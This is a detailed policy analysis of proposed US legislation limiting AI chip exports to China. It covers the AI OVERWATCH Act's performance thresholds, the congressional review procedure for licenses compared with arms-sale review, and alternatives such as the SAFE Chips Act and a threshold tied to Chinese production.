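The date rule would become stricter over time even though its numbers stay the same. A fixed ceiling of 21,000 lets China keep buying chips at that level for as long as somebody makes them. But chipmakers retire old designs, and the date rule would restrict a replacement with the same performance because it was new. Within a few years, chipmakers might produce almost nothing above a TPP of 4,800 that BIS could license, unless a company kept an old production line running for China. People who want the American lead to grow would count this as a strength, but it would surprise anyone who reads the bill as permanently allowing H200-class sales.

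The texts don't define "first marketed for sale". If Nvidia gave the H200 faster memory in 2027, BIS would presumably have to decide, at least at first, whether the result was a new chip.

The other gap is that the date rule for new chips leaves out the memory bandwidth test. A 2027 chip with a TPP of 2,399, a density of 2.9 and memory as fast as Rubin's would be covered because of its bandwidth, but not restricted. It would need a license, which is an improvement on the current 3A090, but BIS would be free to grant one. An administration could therefore still let the H20's successor reach China.

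### The day the act takes effect

Both texts would terminate every existing license to supply covered chips to buyers in countries of concern, with no period for winding down contracts and no exception for goods in transit. This would end the H20 licenses that BIS began granting in August 2025 and the H200 licenses of February 2026.

The commercial damage might be smaller than that suggests. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under its licenses but still took in $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. The April text would have affected that revenue only where those chips reach the covered thresholds.

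A temporary ban would follow, under which BIS would have to deny any application to sell a covered chip to these buyers within one business day of receiving it. This ban would also cover less powerful chips than the ban on restricted chips does, including the H20 and the H200. It would end 14 days after the Secretary of Commerce sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

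Commerce would have to prepare the strategy with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the White House science office, in coordination with the Director of National Intelligence. The strategy must explain how the government plans to win what the texts call the artificial intelligence race, and assess what American chips would do for China's military, intelligence and surveillance services. The June text also requires it to address whether China would slow its own chip program if it could buy American chips, and what AI capabilities countries of concern would have if they relied only on chips and equipment they made themselves. An honest answer to the last question would greatly help Congress judge whether the limits work.

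Neither text sets a deadline for the strategy, so the executive branch would decide how long the "temporary" ban lasted. An administration that wanted to sell H200s could send Congress a cursory strategy within weeks, without needing its approval. If an administration opposed the sales, it could leave the strategy unfinished and keep the ban for years without another vote. The June text requires the strategy to cover China's chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Commerce could use forecasts, but it could also justify waiting for actual figures until after fiscal 2027 ends on 30 September 2027.

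GAO's reviews of the computer limit suggest that requiring a report does not guarantee a good one. An administration in a hurry could likewise meet the AI OVERWATCH Act's reporting requirement by submitting a poor report.

### Changing the numbers

The strategy also starts the clock for changing the thresholds. BIS could add or modify technical parameters for either class by publishing a notice in the Federal Register, but only from 24 months after Commerce submits the strategy. Each change would also have to meet these conditions:

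- It poses "no adverse impact on the national security of the United States".
- At least 30 days before it takes effect, Commerce consults the House foreign affairs and Senate banking committees and sends them an updated strategy.
- The Operating Committee for Export Policy approves it by majority vote.

Suppose the act took effect on 1 January 2027 and Commerce submitted the strategy on 1 October that year. The temporary ban would end on 15 October 2027, but BIS could not change a threshold until October 2029. If the best chip's TPP doubles every 18 months, the limit of 21,000 would by then have fallen from 15 percent of that figure to about 4 percent. If Commerce never submitted the strategy, the thresholds would stay fixed until Congress amended the law.

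Linking the two timelines is awkward because an administration that delays the strategy to keep the temporary ban in place also delays when BIS can adjust the thresholds, including to tighten them. There is no obvious technical reason for the link, but the drafters may have wanted any later change to rest on a considered view of the competition with China.

The committee vote is the condition most likely to matter within the government. When BIS writes a rule today, it only has to consult the other departments, and in ordinary licensing disputes the Commerce official who chairs the committee decides. Under the update clause, with the committee's four departments each casting a vote, a majority means three. Commerce would need two of State, Defense and Energy to support a change, and any two departments could block it.

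This would restrain Commerce more than the president, because all four departments answer to him. The H200 policy began as a presidential announcement, and a president who felt as strongly about a threshold could probably get the departments' votes. Still, three departments would have to endorse the decision, which is more than the January rule required.

The security condition could be very strict or have almost no effect, depending on how it is applied. Read literally, it would forbid almost any loosening, since a faster chip in China must carry some risk. But neither text names an official who must make the finding or requires published reasons. Because the new section would be part of ECRA, decisions under it would also seem to be exempt from ordinary judicial review. A company or advocacy group could argue in court that BIS had skipped the vote or acted too early, but it could hardly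 get a judge to weigh the evidence on national security.

The clause improves in one respect on the 1997 law, which fixed its limit in MTOPS and left officials using that unit long after experts had rejected it. The OVERWATCH texts fix the meaning of TPP and performance density as of 1 January 2026, so BIS couldn't redefine either one for the statute's purposes. But once the waiting period ends, the power to "add" parameters would let BIS introduce a different measure beside them, such as memory bandwidth for restricted chips.

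### What BIS could tighten and what it could not loosen

The update clause applies equally to stricter and looser thresholds. In practice, though, the texts make it easier to tighten controls than to loosen them, because BIS would keep its other powers under ECRA, and most of those can be used to add restrictions.

| Step BIS might want to take | Under the April and June texts |
|---|---|
| Require a license for a chip below every statutory threshold | Allowed at any time |
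| Move that chip into the covered class | Allowed at any time, by adding it to 3A090 |
| Refuse every application to sell H200s to China | Allowed at any time |
| Lower the restricted limit of 21,000 | Only through the update clause |
| Raise the restricted limit of 21,000 | Only through the update clause |
| Free the H20 from the license requirement | Only through the update clause |
| Allow a whole category of covered sales with one general license | Forbidden |
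| License a B200 to a Chinese company | Forbidden while the B200 is restricted |

The second row depends on how the texts refer to BIS's regulations. Several references are to the regulations as they stood on 1 January 2026, including the formulas for TPP and density. The reference to products classified under 3A090 has no such date, so the natural reading is that the covered class grows whenever BIS expands that entry, even though the statutory numbers stay fixed. The class would not shrink in the same way if BIS narrowed the entry. If BIS removed the H200 from 3A090, for example, the chip would still be covered because its TPP exceeds the statutory threshold of 4,800.

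BIS could therefore respond to a new kind of chip as fast as it does now, by sending an "is informed" letter, publishing an interim final rule or going back to a presumption of denial. But it could not make a new restriction permanent on its own. A policy of refusing licenses would last only until an administration changed it, whereas a chip in the restricted class would stay there until the conditions for an update were met.

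The texts would also make announced non-enforcement less useful than it was against the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. An administration might announce that it won't enforce a statute it dislikes, but BIS could not then rescind the law. If a company relied on a press release to ship a B200 to China, a later administration could have five years to bring a case against it. Few general counsels would take that risk for a large order.

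BIS could still loosen the controls somewhat through interpretation. It would initially decide whether a product was "similar" to a listed chip, when a company first marketed it, and whether it was meant for data centers. A lenient reading on any of these questions could let a chip through. But these decisions concern products near a boundary, and no reading of the text would let BIS treat a Rubin as an H200.

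### An exemption for trusted American companies

The act would also loosen a control. The June amendment exempts "trusted United States persons", which in practice would mostly be American cloud companies. They could send covered chips to their own data centers in many countries without the licenses that two sections of BIS's regulations now require. The chips could not go to Macau, Hong Kong or an embargoed country, and the company or its subsidiary would have to keep ownership and control of them once they were running.

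An American company building a data center in Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates could benefit from the act's exception, because BIS has required licenses for advanced chips there since 2023. BIS's November 2026 rule already has a similar exception for American-owned companies in the five countries it added. The act would make that sort of exception a legal entitlement for companies that qualify.

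Congress would leave most of the qualifying standards to BIS, which would have to seek public comment and issue them within 90 days of the act taking effect. The amendment does fix some of the terms:

- The company may not place a majority of its covered computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, outside the United States.
- Entities based in countries of concern may together own no more than 10 percent of it.
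- It must meet security standards on matters such as remote access and the repair and disposal of chips, and it must check who its customers are.
- An annual audit or attestation must confirm that it has followed these rules.

The majority rule is easy to apply. A company whose chips have a combined TPP of 8 billion could keep at most 4 billion abroad, the equivalent of about 253,000 H100s. A large American company could therefore still build abroad on a large scale, but a company that is American mainly on paper could not keep most of its computing power overseas.

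The exemption is weakest on remote access. A cloud company that rents its chips to a Chinese customer still owns and controls them, so the exemption's main condition would not restrict the rental. Any limits would have to come from the security and customer checks that BIS wrote. The provision also includes a preference for chips from factories that support American manufacturing, but the annual audit doesn't cover that preference, so it looks more like a political gesture than a condition.

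Naming two sections of the regulations in the exemption also risks the kind of confusion that the AI Diffusion Rule caused when it moved a license requirement. Like performance thresholds, such references can become outdated. If BIS moved or replaced the requirements in those sections, or imposed new ones elsewhere, the exemption might no longer cover what Congress intended.

### From the GAIN AI Act to the OVERWATCH bills

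Congress came to these thresholds after a different approach failed. In 2025 Banks promoted the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to give American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before selling them to China or another adversary. It set no ceiling on what China could buy. The Senate passed it as part of its defense bill for fiscal year 2026.

The provision did not make it into the final agreement with the House, MeriTalk reported. Nvidia had led a lobbying effort against it with White House support, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million on the campaign and hired dozens of lobbyists.

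Nvidia mainly argued that it had never deprived American customers to supply foreign ones, so the bill would burden sales worldwide to solve a problem that did not exist. That was probably too confident, because when factories and memory suppliers are running at their limits, a chip made for China uses capacity that could have gone to an American order, even if no American customer is formally turned away.

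A better objection is that priority for American buyers is a poor security test. During a shortage, GAIN could have blocked sales of chips that posed little danger, yet it would have let the most powerful chip on the market go to China during a glut because no American wanted it. American companies could also have delayed a competitor's supply by placing orders. If the aim is to limit what China can do, the limit should depend on the chip, and in this respect OVERWATCH is the better design.

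GAIN's central idea returned about a month after the negotiators dropped it, when BIS issued its H200 rule requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. Banks claims this as GAIN's legacy in a statement carried by WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026). He has an obvious interest in claiming credit, but the rule does resemble GAIN. Unlike a requirement set in statute, however, this is a condition BIS can drop whenever the administration wishes.

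The first OVERWATCH bill, H.R. 6875, dates from December 2025, the month of President Trump's H200 announcement. A House committee passed it in January 2026. S. 4456 followed in the Senate in April, and Mast's amendment in June added a clause that would let Congress block a proposed license by joint resolution. On 15 July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that the act had gone into the Senate's defense bill.

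The defense bill then met opposition unrelated to chips. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July because they objected to the war in Iran. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats voting against it for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill before sending the measure on, and President Trump had said he would sign nothing else until that bill reached him.

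Congress has passed an annual defense act every year for decades, which makes it the most reliable vehicle for writing chip limits into statute. But a correction to an outdated threshold might have to wait until Congress settles an unrelated dispute, such as one over a war or voter registration. BIS has delays too, but they usually concern export controls.

### The December text

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December and described it as the product of its own June bill and the bill the House passed in July. In the House, the text is titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It also covers forest management and water projects, and it includes the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment.

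Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, had cleared the chip measures the week before. Lawmakers had been working on them for months, but scrutiny of Nvidia's compliance with export controls sped up the last stage. That scrutiny also led to a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive in early December.

The reported contents differ from the April text in ways that matter.

| Feature | April and June texts | December text, as reported |
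|---|---|---|
| Ban on the most advanced chips | No end date | At least 18 months |
| How the ban defines those chips | TPP, density and date of first marketing | Summaries refer to Blackwell-class chips |
| What Commerce must certify before licensing weaker chips | No harm to national security, the US defense industry or the US lead in installed computing power; safeguards against military use | No harm to US supply or diversion of factory capacity; compliance with existing end-use rules; no unauthorized remote access |
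| Remote access to chips abroad | No general license requirement | Commerce must impose one |

The 18-month figure appears both in Banks's statement and in the account that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, gave Reuters (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). McGuire is also the source for the remote access requirement. BIS imposed such a requirement by rule in November, so the statute would mainly stop a later administration from dropping it.

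"Blackwell-class" describes a generation of Nvidia chips and doesn't reveal the legal test. It would fit the April limit of 21,000, which every full-size Blackwell data center chip exceeds, but it would also fit 25,000 or 30,000. Banks says the act codifies the H200 rule, which makes 21,000 a reasonable guess, since that is BIS's own ceiling. But the negotiators rewrote the certifications, so they may have changed the other numbers too. The published summaries give no thresholds, and they don't cover whether existing licenses would end, how BIS could update the parameters, or whether trusted American companies would get their exemption.

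The new certifications seem easier to satisfy. Under the April text, Commerce would have to certify that a sale would not harm national security or reduce the American lead in total computing power. The December version instead requires certifications about supply, factory capacity, compliance with existing rules and remote access, much of which exporters already have to address under the January rule. An official could make these certifications in good faith while believing that the sale would help China's AI industry. The strategy remains but is now called the American Super Intelligence Victory Strategy.

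Banks presents the December version as affirming President Trump's own policy, which bans the most advanced chips and allows some weaker ones. If so, the act would have little effect until the president wanted to change that policy, for instance by offering Blackwell chips to Beijing. For at least 18 months, he would need Congress's agreement, which he did not need when he allowed the H200.

Because the bill says "at least", the ban could lapse or continue after the minimum period. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, that period would end in late June 2028. With TPP doubling every 18 months, the best chip would then have a TPP of about 280,000. The B200 would be at 13 percent of that frontier and the B300 at 19 percent, while the ceiling for H200-class sales today is at 15 percent. Blackwell chips would then be roughly as far behind the frontier as the chips BIS already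 licenses are now, and an administration could allow them while claiming to keep the same distance between China and the frontier. In the April text, the Blackwell ban had no end date, and the gap would have kept widening until BIS met the conditions for an update or Congress changed the law.

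## Congressional review of individual export licenses

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, BIS could still license covered chips, which fall below the ban, for export to China, but it would have to show Congress each license first. Khawam traces the idea to the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, under which Congress has reviewed large weapons sales for 50 years without ever blocking one through a resolution of disapproval. Much of the appeal of a review procedure is that it doesn't go out of date the way a performance threshold does. Its value for chips depends on whether review makes a difference even though Congress is very unlikely to block a sale.

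### How Congress reviews arms sales

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act requires the executive branch to notify Congress before approving an arms sale above a certain value. The main thresholds have long been $14 million for major equipment, such as aircraft and missiles, and $50 million for other defense goods and services, with higher thresholds for close allies. The executive branch must give notice 30 days before approval, or 15 days for sales to NATO members and a few other allies. Congress can block the sale in that time by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval.

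The act also makes it hard for Senate leaders to avoid a vote. If the Foreign Relations Committee hasn't acted on a resolution after ten days, any senator can move to remove it from the committee, and opponents can't filibuster. The House has no similar procedure, so most of the votes have been in the Senate.

A trigger based on value exempts many transfers from congressional review. The State Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the department had approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates below the notification thresholds since 2017, worth about $11.2 billion. The chip bills have no minimum value, so a license for ten covered chips would need the same notice as one for 100,000.

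### Chadha and the president's veto

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 originally let Congress block an arms sale by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the president doesn't sign. The Supreme Court ended this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). In that case, the immigration service had suspended the deportation of a student who had overstayed his visa, and the House of Representatives had overruled it by a resolution of its own, as immigration law allowed.

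The Court held that the House was in effect making law. Under Article I of the Constitution, a measure that changes someone's legal rights has to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. The arms act's concurrent resolution required votes in both chambers but did not go to the president, so it had the same defect. Congress replaced it with a joint resolution in February 1986. Since then, stopping a sale that the president wants has in practice required a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

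The change affected an arms sale within months. In May 1986 the Senate voted 73 to 22, and the House 356 to 62, to disapprove a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia. Under the old rule, those votes would have blocked the sale. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the number needed.

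Congress has introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, according to Khawam, and none has blocked a sale. Only four appear to have passed both chambers: the one in 1986, and three in 2019 against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed those three, and no override attempt got more than 46 votes in the Senate. Congress has had some success by other means. In 1985 it passed an ordinary law postponing a sale of aircraft and missiles to Jordan, and Reagan shelved the sale a few months later.

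*Chadha* still allows Congress to provide by statute that no license for a covered chip takes effect until both chambers pass a joint resolution approving it. Either chamber could then stop a sale by not acting. This would give Congress far more power than a right to disapprove, but each license would need its own legislation. Neither version of the OVERWATCH text requires such approval.

### The House and Senate texts

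The April Senate bill and the June House amendment have the same notice requirement. At least 30 days before approving a license for a covered chip, the head of BIS must send the application and the proposed license to the House foreign affairs and Senate banking committees. The package must identify the buyer, the quantity, the chips' technical parameters and the license conditions. It must also contain four certifications, the analysis behind them, and an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI. If the Director of National Intelligence disagrees with that assessment, the package can include an alternative one.

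Under the Senate text, BIS may issue the license once the waiting period ends. The House text also bars BIS from issuing it if Congress enacts a joint resolution against the sale within 30 days of receiving the certification.

This difference is smaller than it looks, because a joint resolution of this kind is a law, and Congress can pass a law against a chip sale at any time, whether or not the act mentions such a resolution. The arms act's clause is useful mainly because it comes with a fast procedure, which the House clause lacks. Without it, a committee chair could decline to take up a chip resolution, and 41 senators could filibuster it.

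Neither text includes the Arms Export Control Act's emergency waiver, which the Trump administration used in 2019 to complete the Saudi and Emirati arms sales without the waiting period. Khawam thinks the omission is defensible for the banned chips, since no plausible emergency would require selling them to China, Russia or Iran. The same argument works for covered chips.

It isn't clear which version the December text follows. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would "give Congress power over advanced chip exports", which describes the House version better than it describes a duty to notify. But a short news summary could describe either version that way, and the negotiators rewrote other parts of the review, including the certifications.

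### What Commerce would have to certify

The certifications in the April and June texts are demanding, and for many sales to China an honest official could not sign all four.

| Commerce must certify that | Could this be true of a sale to China? |
|---|---|
| Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms ensure that the buyer has not supported, does not support and will not support Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly | Not for the largest Chinese technology companies; possibly for a foreign company's own data center in China |
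| The sale will not harm the US defense industrial base, including American buyers' access to covered chips and their memory | Yes for unsold stock; doubtful for new production during a shortage |
| The sale will not harm the US advantage over China in total installed processing power | Not if read literally |
| The sale will not harm US national security | Yes, if the official accepts the administration's case for selling chips |

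The first certification is the hardest to make because much of it concerns facts. Commerce would have to state that the US government has no information indicating that the buyer supports or has ever supported these capabilities. The Defense Department lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, so the government does have such information about both.

Commerce would also have to explain how the license conditions deal with any law that obliges companies to help the security services of the buyer's country, as China's 2017 intelligence law does. A condition in an American license can't release a Chinese company from Chinese law. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, also point out that chips can be redirected once they are inside China. A German carmaker's data center in Shanghai would be an easier case, though it must also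 obey Chinese law.

The third certification is hard to make because any sale that adds to China's total computing power reduces the American advantage, unless the chips replace others or the revenue pays for more computing power in the United States. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and China has 10, a ratio of 10 to 1. If China buys one more unit, the ratio falls to 100 ÷ 11, or about 9.1, and the gap shrinks from 90 units to 89.

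An official could read the clause more loosely and certify that one sale is too small to matter. But reviewing licenses one at a time is a poor way to catch small effects that add up. An official could call a license for 0.05 units negligible because it would move the ratio only from 10 to 9.95, even though twenty such licenses would have the same effect as the one-unit sale.

The fourth certification, on national security, would probably restrain the current administration least, because an official who thinks selling chips to China makes the United States safer can sign it in good faith.

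If Commerce applied the wording strictly, these certifications would amount to a ban on selling covered chips to most Chinese companies. Otherwise they would become a formality, and the certification clause sets no penalty for making one carelessly. The narrower certifications reported for the December version would avoid this problem, but they would also give Congress less information about whether a sale was wise.

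### The calendar for one license

Suppose a company applies on Monday 14 June 2027, after the act's temporary ban has ended, to sell H200s to a Chinese firm. The executive order on licensing gives the departments up to 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the president. If they take the full 90 days, BIS can notify Congress on Monday 13 September, and the notice period is 30 days. If they agree within four weeks, BIS can notify Congress on 12 July, and the notice period is 60 days, because the bills extend it for notices given from 10 July to 7 September.

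The table applies the House text to both dates. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a resolution. The first row shows the last day Congress could send him a resolution and still have a day left to override his veto.

| Step | Notice on 13 September | Notice on 12 July |
|---|---|---|
| Congress sends the president a resolution | 29 September | 28 July |
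| The president's time to sign or veto ends | 11 October | 9 August |
| Last day to override a veto | 12 October | 10 August |
| BIS may issue the license | 13 October | 10 September |

Congress therefore has only 16 of the 30 days to read the file, hold any hearing and pass a resolution through both chambers, which is barely possible without a fast-track procedure.

The summer rule makes this worse. It extends the wait before BIS can approve the license but leaves the deadline for enacting a resolution at 30 days. After a July notice, Congress would have to override a veto by 10 August, when both chambers are normally away. BIS would then have to wait another month, even though the resolution clause would no longer apply. This looks like a drafting mistake, and changing one number would fix it.

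The dates also leave some room for strategic timing of notices. A notice sent on 9 July needs only 30 days, so BIS could issue the license on 8 August, in the middle of the recess. A notice sent on 7 September delays the license until 6 November, but one sent a day later delays it only until 8 October.

### What review can do without a vote

Adding a 30-day wait to a licensing process of up to 90 days is a fairly small burden that might annoy a buyer but would rarely stop a sale. The greater risk for a company is losing the sale during the wait because a committee objects or the Chinese government changes its mind.

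Publicity might matter more, although the bills provide less of it than the arms act does. The State Department has to publish the unclassified text of its arms notices in the Federal Register. The chip notices would go to two committees, and ECRA's confidentiality rules would seem to cover them. But the House text allows a joint resolution to name the buyer, the quantity and the technical parameters of the chips. A member with no hope of winning a vote could still introduce a resolution and tell the public that a particular company was about to receive, say, 50,000 H200s. This may be the resolution clause's most useful effect, and the Senate text has no comparable clause.

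In arms sales, the bargaining happens mostly before the formal notice. The State Department shows a proposed sale to the committees in confidence, typically for 20 to 40 days, and staff can ask for classified briefings on the buyer. If the chair or senior minority member of a committee objects, the department generally holds back the notice until they settle the matter. Senator Bob Menendez, then chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, blocked a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey this way. The department sent its formal notice in January 2024, after he had left the post and Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO.

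No statute requires the department to respect a hold. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Khawam argues that holds work because both branches benefit from them. He doubts this would be true of chips, because Congress would be reviewing sales over the administration's objections. The Senate Banking Committee also has no tradition of holding up arms sales, which the Foreign Relations Committee handles.

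There are decent reasons for more optimism. Commerce needs these two committees for its budget requests, its nominations and any future change to ECRA, and Congress tends to write stricter laws when an agency ignores it. An official who has to sign a certification about Tencent may also ask for better evidence than one who only has to approve a file. The official would have more reason to do so knowing that the Director of National Intelligence could dissent and that Congress might read the dissent alongside the certification.

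### Too many licenses and too few engineers

A review process designed for arms such as fighter jets would have to handle a large volume of chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, including chips for Alibaba and Tencent. The approved chips were about a quarter of those requested and far more than the small quantities in the first H200 licenses in February.

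The committees' workload depends more on the number of licenses than on the number of chips. BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year. If it approved them all, the committees would receive about two notices a week from that source and have roughly eight open at any time. A few well-qualified people could manage that. The work would be harder at first, because the April and June texts cancel existing licenses, and companies would reapply for many of those sales at once.

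Neither committee was set up to judge whether a data center in Hangzhou can keep military users off its servers. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on such questions. GAO has technical staff, but its reviews take months and could easily come too late, as they often did for the old computer limits. The committees would mostly check Commerce's analysis against whatever the intelligence agencies and outside experts told them. Commercial secrecy would make outside help harder to get, because staff could not simply send a confidential application to an academic who knows the chips.

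Congress's workload would probably shrink over time, because the April and June texts ban nearly every covered chip first marketed after 1 January 2026, and the licenses left to review would increasingly concern old products. Khawam sees a strong argument for using review instead of a ban for the most advanced chips too, because inertia can keep a statutory ban in force after the reasons for it have gone. Review would then matter much more, but every license would go ahead unless two thirds of each chamber voted to stop it, and the history of arms sales suggests that Congress wouldn't reach that majority.

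### Two tools Congress already has

ECRA already requires Commerce to give a committee any information it has obtained under the export regulations, including licensing files, if the committee's chair or senior minority member requests it. Two members used this power in 2026, with different results.

On 23 July Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about a possible gap in the foundry rule of January 2025. The rule presumes that advanced chips are controlled, but the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn* (2026) sets out her argument that this has no effect on shipments to destinations where no license is required. She argues that once BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses nearly worldwide, a factory could again make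 chips for an unvetted middleman in a third country, as happened with Huawei.

Commerce does not appear to have answered publicly. ECRA's clause sets no deadline or penalty, and a senator in the minority can't issue a subpoena alone. Commerce might also have argued that the clause covers what companies submit, such as license applications, and not the agency's internal papers on why it had left a gap open.

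Brian Mast, who sponsors the OVERWATCH Act in the House, had more success. He was asking for license files, which the clause plainly covers, and he was a member of the president's party and chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. On 19 November he published the license data on Nvidia and AMD, which the committee called the most detailed disclosure in ECRA's history. The committee said the documents also show that Nvidia asked to rely on possible fronts for chip smuggling to help with its sales. ECRA normally forbids members to disclose confidential files unless the full committee finds that secrecy would be contrary to the national interest.

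His disclosure shows how much Congress can learn without a new law, but it came after BIS had approved the licenses and depended on one chairman's interest. Automatic notice would inform both committees, regardless of who chaired them, before BIS approved a license.

The Congressional Review Act lets Congress overturn agency rules but not individual licenses. Congress could have used it to overturn the January rule that made H200 sales possible. Disapproval would have restored the presumption of denial and barred BIS from issuing a substantially similar rule without a new law.

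Its procedure is also much better than the House chip clause's. Thirty senators can force a resolution out of committee after 20 days, opponents can't filibuster it, and long recesses don't count toward the review period. When an agency fails to submit a rule, the Senate can start that period by printing a GAO opinion in the Congressional Record, as Warren did with the opinion on the AI Diffusion Rule.

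The president can still veto a resolution, and is unlikely to sign one against a chip policy he announced himself. Congress used the act against about 20 rules before 2025, almost all of them issued under a previous administration and opposed by the new president. The act is therefore most useful just after a change of president, and it can loosen controls as easily as tighten them. A new administration and a Congress that agreed with it could remove a strict chip rule issued in the last administration's final months and keep BIS from bringing it back.

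## Statutes that expire, adjust themselves or leave the numbers to the agency

Congress can also combine a statute with agency judgment. Since 2025, members have proposed limits that BIS could loosen only after a waiting period, a threshold that would move with Chinese production, and duties whose technical details BIS would set. Two of these proposals, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, are in the negotiated defense bill. Shepardson and Freifeld reported on 8 December that the House could vote on the bill that week.

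### Floors and fixed rules

A floor is the least strict rule an agency may apply. The agency can adopt a stricter one, much as a state can set its minimum wage above the federal one but not below it. Under a fixed rule, the agency can't make the rule stricter or looser.

Suppose a statute forbids BIS to license sales to China of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. If the statute sets a floor for controls, BIS may also refuse to license a chip at 15,000, but it may not license one at 25,000. If the statute sets a fixed rule, BIS also may not restrict the chip at 15,000.

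A statutory ban on licenses above some number works as a floor, even if the statute doesn't use that word, because BIS can still control other goods under its general ECRA power. That would change only if Congress also took that power away, and none of the chip bills does so.

A statutory floor causes trouble mainly when it becomes too strict, because exporters of products that no longer matter have to wait for Congress or for whatever update procedure the act provides. If a designer builds a chip just under the floor, BIS can respond with a letter or a rule.

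### A ban that BIS could not loosen for 30 months

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025, days before President Trump announced the H200 policy. The bill, often described as a 30-month ban, would require Commerce to deny licenses for at least 30 months, after which the executive branch could update the technical parameters "as it sees fit", according to a summary from the lead sponsor's office (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2025).

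The bill itself, the US Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), is stricter. Its duty to deny licenses has no end date. After 30 months Commerce may change the numbers that define an advanced chip, but only if the End-User Review Committee approves by majority vote and Commerce briefs two congressional committees at least 30 days before publishing the change. The briefing must cover how the resulting sales would affect leading Chinese AI companies and China's military and cyber capabilities.

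The End-User Review Committee, which includes Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury, normally decides which companies go on BIS's trade blacklist. It needs a majority to add a company but a unanimous vote to remove one. The SAFE Chips Act would require only a majority for Commerce to tighten or loosen the limits. If the sponsors wanted limits that were hard to loosen, they could have required a unanimous vote for loosening them.

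The computing thresholds are the same as those for covered chips in the AI OVERWATCH Act, so the bill would ban sales of the H200. The bandwidth thresholds are much higher, and they seem to have been written around one product:

| Test | SAFE Chips Act limit | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP, at a density of 1.6 or more | 2,400 | 2,368 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,100 | 4,000 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,100 | 900 |
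| Both bandwidths combined (GB/s) | 5,000 | 4,900 |

The H20 is below every limit. Like the OVERWATCH texts, the bill also covers chips similar to those in 3A090, so BIS could still decide that the H20 was covered. But judging by the limits, the sponsors seem to have meant to leave H20 sales to BIS, which was already licensing them.

If the act took effect on 1 January 2027, Commerce could first change the numbers on 1 July 2029. If the best chip's TPP doubles every 18 months, the threshold of 4,800 would by then be about 1 percent of it. To exempt a chip from the ban, BIS would also have to remove it from 3A090, because the act covers every data center chip in that entry regardless of speed. BIS could tighten the ban much faster by adding chips to 3A090.

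*SAFE Chips Act of 2025*, a page on the legislative tracker wtfvote.us, lists no action on the bill since its referral to the Senate banking committee, and the bill isn't one of the three chip measures in the defense bill. Its 30-month period starts on the day of enactment, so an administration couldn't delay the start, unlike that of the 24-month period in the April and June OVERWATCH texts.

### A threshold tied to what China can make

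John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a moving limit in a letter to the Commerce Secretary in August 2025. The letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), rejects limits based on the American frontier, such as selling China the fourth-best American chip, because these let China improve as fast as American designers do. It proposes two limits instead:

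Chip limit = performance of the best chip China makes at commercial scale + a small margin

Room for sales = 10% of US computing power − China's own production

BIS would measure chips by TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The second limit deals with quantity, which a per-chip limit ignores.

The letter puts American deployments in 2025 at around 14 million AI chips and cites a Commerce projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Suppose, as a rough example, that each American chip matches an H100 and each Huawei chip is a 910C, with a TPP of 12,500.

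| Quantity | Billion TPP |
|---|---|
| US deployments (14 million × 15,832) | 221.6 |
| Cap for China at 10% | 22.2 |
| Huawei's production (200,000 × 12,500) | 2.5 |
| Room for sales | 19.7 |

If the margin were 10 percent, the chip limit would be 13,750, and American companies could sell China about 1.4 million chips at that level. The H200, at 15,832, would exceed the limit. If the average American chip were only half as fast as an H100, which is possible because the 14 million surely include many weaker ones, the number they could sell would fall to about 620,000.

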